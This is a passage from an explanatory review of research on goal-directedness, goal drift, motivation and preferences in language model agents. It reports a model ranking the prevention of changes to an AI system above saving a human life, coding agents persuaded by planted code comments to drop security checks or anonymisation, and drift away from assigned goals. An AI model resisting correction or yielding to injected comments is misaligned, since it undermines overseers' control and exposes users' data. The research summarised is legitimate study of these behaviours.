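An ordinary benchmark would rate the two models as equal. On this measure, B did everything it could and A didn't.

Three harder tasks work in the same way. In the first, the model is told the blocks' heights at the start and must divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. The researchers separately test whether it can think of the possible arrangements, calculate their heights and pick the best. The second task also requires the model to build the towers, but each action has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and random Wikipedia passages interrupt the game just as often. The third combines all the earlier demands without giving the model the heights.

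In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when it had to choose the arrangement first, so its goal-directedness score was lower. The longer text of the larger tasks didn't explain the drop.

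The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. This order also mostly matched the results of a separate test in which a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model, at least in tasks involving blocks.

The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". The encouraging prompt improved its two-block towers and the discouraging one made them worse, especially with five blocks to choose from. Even with encouragement, the model stayed far below its predicted score, which is odd for one of the two most goal-directed models in the study. The averages over three, four and five blocks may hide large differences.

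The argument's weakest assumption is that a model that measures once is neglecting its goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that balances these aims against building a slightly taller tower might be pursuing all of them rather well, but the measure only counts effort toward the goal in the prompt. The measure also relies on a short subtask needing less goal-directedness than the whole task, because a model that made little effort on both would get a perfect score.

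Developers have since replaced all eight models, so the scores are out of date, but the method can be applied to other models. Applying it to the research agents would be difficult because research divides into subtasks much less neatly than building towers of blocks does. Someone would have to list the separate skills that go into a good paper, test each alone, and predict from the results how good a paper the agent should produce.

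### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that Everitt worked on, proposes a measure that doesn't involve capabilities. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For example, it's easier to predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it wants to win than by tracing the electricity through its chips. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a number for how much attributing a goal to a system helps us predict what it does.

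Their example is a mouse that smells cheese either to its left or to its right and then goes one way. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it has a utility of −1. To predict the mouse's behaviour from this goal, they need a model of a creature that wants cheese but may not be very good at getting it. For each level of success, they choose the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) For a single choice this gives

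p(action) = exp(β × utility of the action) ÷ sum of exp(β × utility) over all actions

where β says how reliably the creature acts on its goal. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more consistently. MEG is then

MEG = highest value over β of the average of [log p(action taken) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)]

If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting β is about 0.69, which makes the formula predict 80 per cent as well. The average log probability of that prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting 50 per cent for each action gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always found the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely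 to be an accident.

The two measures can give very different scores. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might be able to go the right way only 60 per cent of the time. If it does that well, its MEG is 0.02, barely above random, but its GD is 1. Everitt and colleagues list the earlier paper among those that don't separate goal-directedness from ability. MEG does have the advantage that researchers don't have to divide the task into parts. When the goal is unknown, they can also search through many possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour.

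MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only in a small grid world with a cliff. As they made the goal region larger, a perfect player's score fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Using MEG on language models also faces serious obstacles, since the calculation may be far too slow for complicated settings and the result depends on what the researcher thinks to measure. Any system that responds to each situation in a fixed way gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces. It would therefore be rather pointless to calculate a language model's MEG with respect to its own text, and researchers would have to look at its effects on something else, such as files or bank balances.

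### Looking for a goal inside the model

On Dennett's view, behaviour alone can justify attributing goals to a system. Someone who objects that a model merely acts as if it had a goal is instead requiring that the model contain a representation of the goal, and of its own situation, that guides what it does.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for both kinds of evidence in one model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate mazes of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole maze as text, including its own position and the goal's, and chose one step at a time. A standard search program calculated the best steps for comparison.

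The model's behaviour looked goal-directed. It chose worse steps in larger and more cluttered mazes, as expected, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its mistaken steps went toward it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys are useful in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

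They then trained a small second network, called a probe, to guess what was in each square of the maze from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an output. The activations apparently contain a rough map of the maze, because the probe got about 70 per cent of squares right and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest mazes. It was poor at identifying walls.

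This map offers another way to judge a mistake. A model that steps left when it should step right may have ignored its goal or misjudged where the goal was. Arghal and colleagues calculated the best steps for the blurry decoded map instead of the real maze. On average, 57.9 per cent of the steps that were wrong in the maze were right on the map. Judged by the map, more than half of the apparent lapses could come from a system that pursues its goal with bad information. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four directions and often more than one of them is best. Across all steps, the real maze explained the model's choices slightly better than the decoded map did, perhaps because the probe could pick only one square for each position.

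Another probe tested whether the model's next ten steps could be predicted from its activations. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe predicted the next step correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before the reasoning and 25 per cent by chance. It predicted all of the next five steps correctly about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. So the activations contain some trace of a plan, but it weakens quickly for later steps.

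The model could encode this map without using it to choose its steps. To test whether the map guides the model, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. If the model uses the map, its steps should change. They changed when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the words describing the maze or just before the answer. Replacing a single layer at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect. Replacing every layer is close to giving the model a different maze, so the change is weak evidence that the map in particular guides the model.

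Capable agents already meet Dennett's standard in many settings. For example, assuming that a coding agent is trying to pass the tests predicts its behaviour better than most alternatives. No one has yet shown that even a small model in a small maze meets the second standard. That standard still matters in practice because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, a goal that fits past behaviour may stop fitting in new circumstances. An agent that learned "fetch the key" and one that learned "reach the exit" behave the same until somebody removes the door, but a researcher who could read their goals directly could tell them apart before then.

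### Keeping the goal

An agent must also keep pursuing its goal throughout a task. In goal drift, an agent gradually moves away from its original objective, and longer tasks leave more time for this to happen.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift with a simulated investment firm. A model managed the firm's shares with a single goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that put pressure on it to act against that goal, for instance by praising competitors who cared only about profit, but nobody told it to change its goal. The drift score compares the share of its budget that the model puts into suitable companies with and without such pressure. If the share is 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2.

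All four models drifted, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, though a prompt that called the goal their "one and only goal" reduced this a lot. They found it harder to change course in another version, where they had to pursue profit temporarily, notice when the fund had reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. They were more likely to keep their old polluting shares than to buy new polluting ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best by far, and never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs.

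Arike and colleagues tested whether the models drifted because they lost track of instructions tens of thousands of words back. When they replaced the temporary phase with one long message of repeated filler, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the model but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The models seemed to be copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, even when it was meaningless. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

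Newer models drift much less, but the copying problem remains. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others in the same simulation. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed practically no drift in 30 rounds. When they took over from the older GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted for 30 rounds, several continued in the wrong direction, and others recognised the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the different versions of the experiment.

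One of their tests shows that drift is hard to define. They let a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then silently changed the goal in its original instructions from profit to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The paper counts this as drift, but a person who kept to the goal she had followed for 15 rounds, despite a change in her written instructions, might reasonably call herself persistent.

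Agents can also drift because goals conflict. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and twelve programming jobs, and planted comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule favoured speed over security checks, GPT-5 mini broke it more and more often, and by the ninth job it did so in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it kept following the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar bias toward security over convenience. This doesn't look like forgetting, which should affect both rules equally. The agents seem to be acting on values they acquired in training, and some of the rules were bad, such as writing passwords into the code. But comments also persuaded Grok Code Fast 1 to stop anonymising personal data, so an agent that gives way to good arguments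 may also give way to bad ones.

Agents can lose track of a goal in everyday use, even when nobody applies pressure. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify an actress from a film and then look up something about her. It found her name with its first search, then spent three more searches on the same film. Each search was sensible by itself, but the agent was pursuing a subgoal instead of the original goal.

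Shen and colleagues trained a second model to watch for this and step in. Across seven sets of search questions, it raised scores by 6.66 points when it intervened about once per task, and by 17.11 points when it intervened as often as possible. The same supervisor without the training added only 1.84 points. The search agents were unchanged, but the improvement may not come entirely from ability they already had, because the supervisor also reasons about the question and may contribute its own ideas. The more an agent depends on such help, the less autonomous it is, although the agent and supervisor together can still work without a person.

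### Working out the goal

In all these experiments, the model had a stated goal. In ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games without instructions, it must work out the goal itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, includes "goal-setting" among the abilities tested, meaning identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions.

An agent sees a grid of coloured squares, sends an action, and gets a new grid. It doesn't know what its actions do, which object it controls, or what counts as winning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that the agent has to infer the goal from sparse feedback and then plan several moves toward it. If a level ends when a small blue square lands on a blue outline, the agent has one clue about what the next level will require. Early levels introduce one rule at a time, and later levels combine them. The score depends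 on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so an agent that wins by trying everything gets a low score.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It also wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements, in a shorthand it made up as it went along.

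The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, whereas the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. OpenAI had already complained about this limit in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level, and says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

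The table adds two figures from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The article criticizes many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's score in one harness with Sol's in the other.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
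| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The newer model gained about 55 points with the harness held fixed, while the better harness added about 37 with the model held fixed. TNW's headline is therefore overstated, since the model accounts for the larger difference. Even tripling Sol's 7.8 per cent would give only 23.4 per cent.

The third row is the most surprising, because Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no extended reasoning than with the Standard harness and as much reasoning as it could use. Without extended reasoning, Astra had little reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit presumably came from keeping a fuller record of the game. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. According to TNW, on games that Astra solved both ways, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

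The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them alike, but the 99.9 per cent score seems better for judging whether a system can infer an unstated goal. The Provider Adapter supplies memory, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it supplies hints about the rules, so Astra still had to work out the goal of each game. This ability belongs to the model and its memory together, but people also need memory to play unfamiliar games well.

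The low scores in March are harder to interpret than the high ones in September. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. If that's right, a model could fail because it couldn't make out the shapes in a grid of numbers, and its score would be weak evidence of whether it could have inferred the goal. The block towers had the same problem, and nobody has divided these games into subtasks to solve it.

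The games also require less than the term "goal-setting" suggests. A designer chose each game's win condition and the agent only has to discover it, although the paper says that the agent must decide what to target from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". A model trained on text about thousands of games has learned a lot about what designers tend to choose, such as matching colours or reaching exits. The same kind of knowledge led GPT-OSS-20B to collect keys that did not open anything.

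## Whether language models have motives or set their own goals

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show that a model ever has a goal nobody gave it. People can set goals in several ways that look alike from outside. If the research assistant in the battery laboratory picked one of several projects her boss offered, she would show only a preference among other people's goals. When she checked the temperature log, she was pursuing a subgoal that served the additive project. When she asked to study the slowly discharged cells instead, she adopted a final goal (one pursued for its own sake) that nobody had supplied.

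Language model agents clearly form subgoals, as GPT-OSS-20B did when it fetched a key to get through a locked door. Models also choose fairly consistently among tasks and outcomes that people offer them. There is much less evidence that they adopt final goals of their own. Subgoals and final goals can be hard to tell apart, because an agent can develop new goals while pursuing old ones, as *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) explains. For example, an agent that has learned to crack open one kind of object may start trying to crack open others.

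### How training could produce a motive

Most pretraining text comes from people who wanted something. Someone who writes a letter of complaint wants a refund, and a character in a novel who misses the last train looks for somewhere to sleep. A network that predicts such text well has to keep track of what people want, because this affects what they say and do next. Pretraining therefore lets a model continue text as almost any kind of person would, including a miser or a saint, but it doesn't give the model a single set of motives.

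Reinforcement learning narrows this range. In its simplest form, the training program changes the parameters after each attempt as follows:

change in parameters = η × R(τ) × ∇ log p(τ)

R(τ) is the score of an attempt τ, η is a small step size, and ∇ log p(τ) is the direction that makes the attempt more probable. The score determines how far the parameters move, but the model doesn't normally receive it as an input. So training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring behaviour, whether or not that was a desire for reward.

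A model that learns to write programs that pass tests might have acquired something like a wish to write correct programs, to pass tests, or to please whoever is asking. It might also have acquired only useful habits, such as running the tests before finishing. All of these would earn similar scores in training, but they would lead to different behaviour if a test were faulty. A model could even learn to aim at the score itself, since a capable model has learned from its training text how developers score models. We can't tell from the formula alone which of these a model has learned.

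### Curiosity and self-made tasks

In machine learning, intrinsic motivation usually means a reward that a program calculates from the agent's own experience instead of from success at an outside task. A common version is a curiosity bonus. The agent predicts what it will observe after each action, and earns more when the prediction is wrong:

total reward = outside reward + c × ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

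The last term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations, and c sets how much curiosity counts. Suppose a robot observes only the brightness of a room, on a scale from 0 to 1. It opens a door, predicts 0.2 and measures 0.9, so the squared error is 0.49. If c is 0.1, the bonus is 0.049. After several visits the robot predicts 0.88, the bonus shrinks to 0.00004, and other doors become more attractive.

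This bonus has a well-known flaw. An agent that seeks prediction errors may watch the static on an untuned television forever, because nobody can predict it. Researchers can avoid this by rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of the errors.

A curiosity bonus rewards single actions, whereas a language model can write down a whole goal in words. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that accepts prompts and feedback from users but sets its own task. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses this ability in training. One model both invents tasks and solves them, and it learns from both without any data that people have prepared. A later study, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), describes the version for programming tasks, which works roughly like this:

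1. The model, acting as proposer, writes a task about a short program.
2. A computer runs the program to check that the task is valid and to find the right answer.
3. The same model, acting as solver, attempts the task.
4. The training program rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for useful tasks, and adjusts the model's parameters accordingly.

If the program doubles a number and adds 3, the solver might have to give the output for an input of 4, find an input that produces 11, or reconstruct the program from examples. The quantity that training tries to increase is the average of

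proposer's reward + λ × solver's reward

where λ sets the balance between finding good tasks and solving them. A task that the solver always or never gets right teaches it little. One simple rule is to give the proposer nothing if the solver never succeeds, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate. A task that the solver gets right one time in eight would then earn 0.875, and one it always gets right would earn nothing.

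The model picks its own exercises, but developers decided that it should do exercises and what makes a good one, so it isn't choosing a final goal. This kind of training also doesn't necessarily make the model want to explore, for the same reason that rewarding a model doesn't necessarily make it want reward. The model may learn to invent excellent exercises only when asked.

### Three readings of a preference

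Suppose a model says it would rather write a poem than count to a billion. This statement could express a stable disposition that also guides what the model does. It could come from a role that the prompt evokes, such as a friendly assistant who likes creative work. Or the model could be repeating what people tend to write about poems and counting.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) associates the role reading with Murray Shanahan and his colleagues, and describes a view that language models are superpositions of a huge number of possible characters, with no single stable identity. The paper also cites evidence that such characters correspond to stable patterns inside a model. If a model played one character almost everywhere, this would be nearly the same as having a disposition, and the difference would hardly matter for predicting its behaviour.

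The readings do make different predictions, although none of these tests is decisive alone.

| Test | Stable disposition | Role | Repeated human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the character or situation in the prompt | The preference mostly stays | The preference changes to suit the character | The answer follows whatever people usually write in that situation |
| Make a preferred outcome depend on the model's work | The model works harder or longer | It does so if the character would | Its work stays the same, unless the text calls up a familiar pattern |
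| Ask about something that people enjoy but a model can't do | The answer takes the model's situation into account | The answer suits the character | The answer matches what people say |

### What models say about their motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, from 0 to 100. The 1,305 tasks included explaining code in plain language, planning a holiday and counting from 1 to 1 billion. The models, all old by now, were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open-weight models. In separate sessions, the models did the tasks, and another model graded the results for quality, completeness, apparent effort and other criteria.

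The ratings were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88 when models rated the same tasks twice. Task category explained 68 per cent of the variation in ratings, with coding rated high and repetitive work low. Models also tended to do better on the tasks they rated higher. The correlation with overall performance was 0.33 for ratings given before the task and 0.41 for ratings given afterwards, so the ratings account for very roughly 11 to 17 per cent of the differences in performance.

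The researchers then offered the models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and do it. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. However, the researchers stopped each model as soon as it chose. The models may have been ready to do the work, but the experiment shows only that their choices agree with their ratings, not that they would give anything up to get the task they prefer.

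Ability could explain much of the link between models' motivation ratings and their performance. A model that can't count to a billion may give the task a low rating for that reason and then do it badly. When Nahum and colleagues asked the models to break their motivation down into parts, a combination of mastery and lack of fear correlated at 0.80 with overall motivation. Testing each skill alone, as Everitt and colleagues did with towers of blocks, could separate ability from motivation.

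Nahum and colleagues also began some tasks with a sentence meant to change the models' motivation. Promising $1,000 raised the ratings, and saying that effort would make no difference lowered them. The discouraging sentences also made the work shorter and worse, but one of them told the model that "there is no point in trying hard", which an obedient model might treat as an instruction. The encouraging sentences had mixed effects on the work. A threat to take money away generally worked better than a promise of money, which resembles the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

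The clearest sign of human influence comes from a survey of 162 people, who rated how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with what participants expected of people and 0.39 with what they expected of AI, although the two sets of expectations were unrelated. For example, the models gave a high motivation rating to volunteering at an animal shelter, which participants expected of people but not of AI. Since a language model can't do this work, the rating probably comes from what people write about volunteering, or from the model playing the role of a kind person.

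Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, but leave open which stage of training produced it. Their results fit all three readings. A better test would pair tasks that the model can do equally well, make the one it prefers take more steps, and have the model actually do the task it chooses. If models still chose the preferred task when prompted to play a different character, the case for the disposition reading would be much stronger.

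### Whether preferences fit together

Someone with stable values shouldn't prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. The best-known study of whether models' preferences are consistent in this way is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty.

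They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much the model values each outcome, that would predict its choices. They assumed that utilities vary a little from one occasion to the next, which gives

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is how much its utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of utilities also predicts choices that the researchers held back, the preferences are coherent.

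Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of three outcomes formed a circle like the one with the drinks, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting in a certain museum to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

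Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues say it might deny this if asked directly.

One objection is that models sometimes choose whichever option comes first. GPT-4o picked "A" when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and also when the two were swapped. But it consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking "A" as a way of expressing indifference, and count it as a 50–50 choice. This seems right here, because GPT-4o's choices above and below $3,000 make sense.

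Translating the questions, rephrasing them or adding typos barely changed the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have acquired value systems, and that these become more coherent as models get larger. Larger models' utilities resembled each other more, probably because they learned from much of the same text. This similarity supports the idea that the preferences come from human writing, but it doesn't show that the models merely repeat that writing, since people get many of their values from other people too.

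Ajayi and colleagues used a harder test, which checks whether a model that prefers A to B still prefers A when A improves. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if its probability of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell as that outcome improved. On average, models passed only 59.5 per cent of comparisons. When they compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time, so confusion about the ladders doesn't explain the failures.

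This test is too strict because a single small fall in probability fails the whole comparison, even when the overall trend is upward, as it usually was. It is also too lenient because a model that gives the same answer at every step passes. Claude Opus 4.6's choices changed very little from one step to the next, which may partly explain why it had the highest pass rate, at 80 per cent.

The study weakens the claim that coherence grows with size. GPT-5.4 mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Reasoning before answering made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more coherent. Models were most consistent about saving lives and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about religion and freedom, so models may be reproducing contradictions in their training text. That would favour the third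 reading, at least for those two subjects.

### Preferences in a Reddit post

Preferences that stay the same when a question is reworded may still depend on the task the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same kinds of choices with no stated purpose and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a related experiment on one model's opinions of countries, paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons, while changing the writing task did so in 22 of 60.

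The broad order of outcomes was very stable across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. Models preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to owing it, whatever they were writing. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which models would trade one outcome for another changed even more, and for a typical pair the highest rate across the five contexts was about 2.5 times the lowest. GPT-4o's rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life might therefore have been quite different if someone had asked it to write a news article.

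The contexts also affected how models ranked their own interests. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video blog, and for none in the other three contexts.

The idea that the models are playing a role explains these shifts well, although no one assigned them one. A ghostwriter who makes different choices in a Reddit post and a school essay hasn't necessarily changed her own values. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. It would help to give models the same choices in each context and have those choices affect the rest of the task, so that they weren't just part of the text the models were writing.

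The stable part of the ranking could reflect a disposition, but the model could also be repeating a common view, since almost everyone who writes about the subject thinks a saved life is better than a debt. Preferences that few people share would be better evidence of a disposition if they stayed the same across contexts.

### Whether a preferred outcome improves the work

Preferences count as motives only if they affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested for this effect. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and again found coherent rankings. These rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

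The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking of outcomes in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged which piece was better without being shown the outcomes.

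| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a great effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

Offering models what they claimed to prefer made no detectable difference in any of the four kinds of writing. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't improve their work compared with a competition where nothing was at stake. The models were capable of better work, because a plea for effort produced clearly better writing. Letting them reason before they wrote essays didn't help either.

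A model might reasonably doubt that an essay would save anyone's life. But the models did take some account of the sponsor, since they wrote worse when it was going to pay for something harmful. The most natural conclusion is that a model's choice between two outcomes shows which one it calls better, but that this judgement usually doesn't motivate it. The models responded to instructions and to the role of a world-class writer, as the role reading predicts.

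The models' worse writing for harmful causes is the best candidate for a motive in this study, because nobody asked them to write badly. Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so training may have produced a disposition that affects a model's work even when it doesn't refuse. A useful next step would be to ask models to play characters who approve of the cause. If the writing still got worse, role-playing would be a poor explanation for the decline.

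Other studies disagree about how far models' preferences predict their behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment when answering standard questions about preferences than when playing strategic games. People also describe themselves as more generous than they are, so this gap alone doesn't favour any of the three readings.

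*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. When models worked as agents and their work led to a donation, how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. A preference might affect persistence more easily than essay quality, because persisting involves repeated decisions to continue. Researchers could check this by giving the same models both kinds of work with the same recipients. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the strongest models because of cost, so their result may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026.

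### Agents without a task

Unlike these experiments, which all gave models something to choose or do, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave six models no task. Each model had a memory and could send messages to a human operator, who mostly just answered. Whenever the model finished a response, a program started it again with its earlier messages and a note it had written to itself. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

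Agents carried out projects in seven of the 18 runs, ran experiments on their own behaviour in four, and wrote philosophy about their own nature in the other seven. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. Grok 4 did something different in each of its three runs.

In one run, o3 decided to build a store of knowledge and began with how ants find their way. It came up with a "negative pheromone" that would mark bad routes, turned the idea into an algorithm and wrote a simulation. It could not run the code, so it worked through the simulation in text and found four bugs. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes instead.

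Nobody had suggested ants to o3, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to a model adopting its own final goal. But the prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", required it to choose what to explore, and ended with "Enjoy!" So o3 chose its own project, but it didn't decide to have one. The harness also restarted the models after every cycle, so they never had to begin anything themselves.

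The best evidence for a disposition is that GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each behaved consistently across runs. A model trained heavily on assignments might well give itself one when nobody else does. Szeider used settings that allowed little randomness in word choice, so three similar runs are weaker evidence than they seem, although Grok 4 still varied under such settings. He thinks the behaviour most plausibly comes from training on human text, and stories about an AI system left alone to think are common. To test whether the behaviour reflects a disposition or the prompt's explorer role, researchers could describe the same set-up as a maintenance program waiting for work. If o3 still started a project and Opus still turned to philosophy, the explorer role couldn't be the main cause.

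There seems to be no direct replication, but *OpenLife* (2026) describes a longer experiment in which six agents lived on the chat service Discord. At first the agents almost only reacted to people and to each other. Their spontaneous activity rose steeply after the designers changed the set-up, and stayed high when the designers later gave each agent a basic income of $15 a day. The designers made several changes during the run, and say they can't cleanly separate emergent behaviour from the effects of reframing the agents' situation. They also define "spontaneous" generously, counting any message sent when nobody had written to the agent for 15 minutes.

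Sticking with a project for ten cycles isn't strong evidence of a goal either. In the investment-firm experiments, models seemed to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, and Szeider's agents received their earlier messages at every restart. A stricter test would give an agent an ordinary assignment and more time and money than it needs, without inviting it to explore. If the agent had a final goal of its own, it might spend the extra time and money on that goal, and return to it even after being restarted without its notes.

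## How far agents can work alone, and why they fail

An agent can have a clear goal and still often need human help. The strongest agents now complete about a week of skilled human work without help, according to the best-known measure of this ability. But agents at OpenAI fail about two-thirds of the company's internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents running simple shops have made mistakes that few shop assistants would. Much of this difference comes from what each test counts as a task.

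### From task lengths to a time horizon

The measure, called a time horizon, comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task, so times of one hour and four hours would make it a two-hour task. An agent then attempts every task, normally six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

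P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time.

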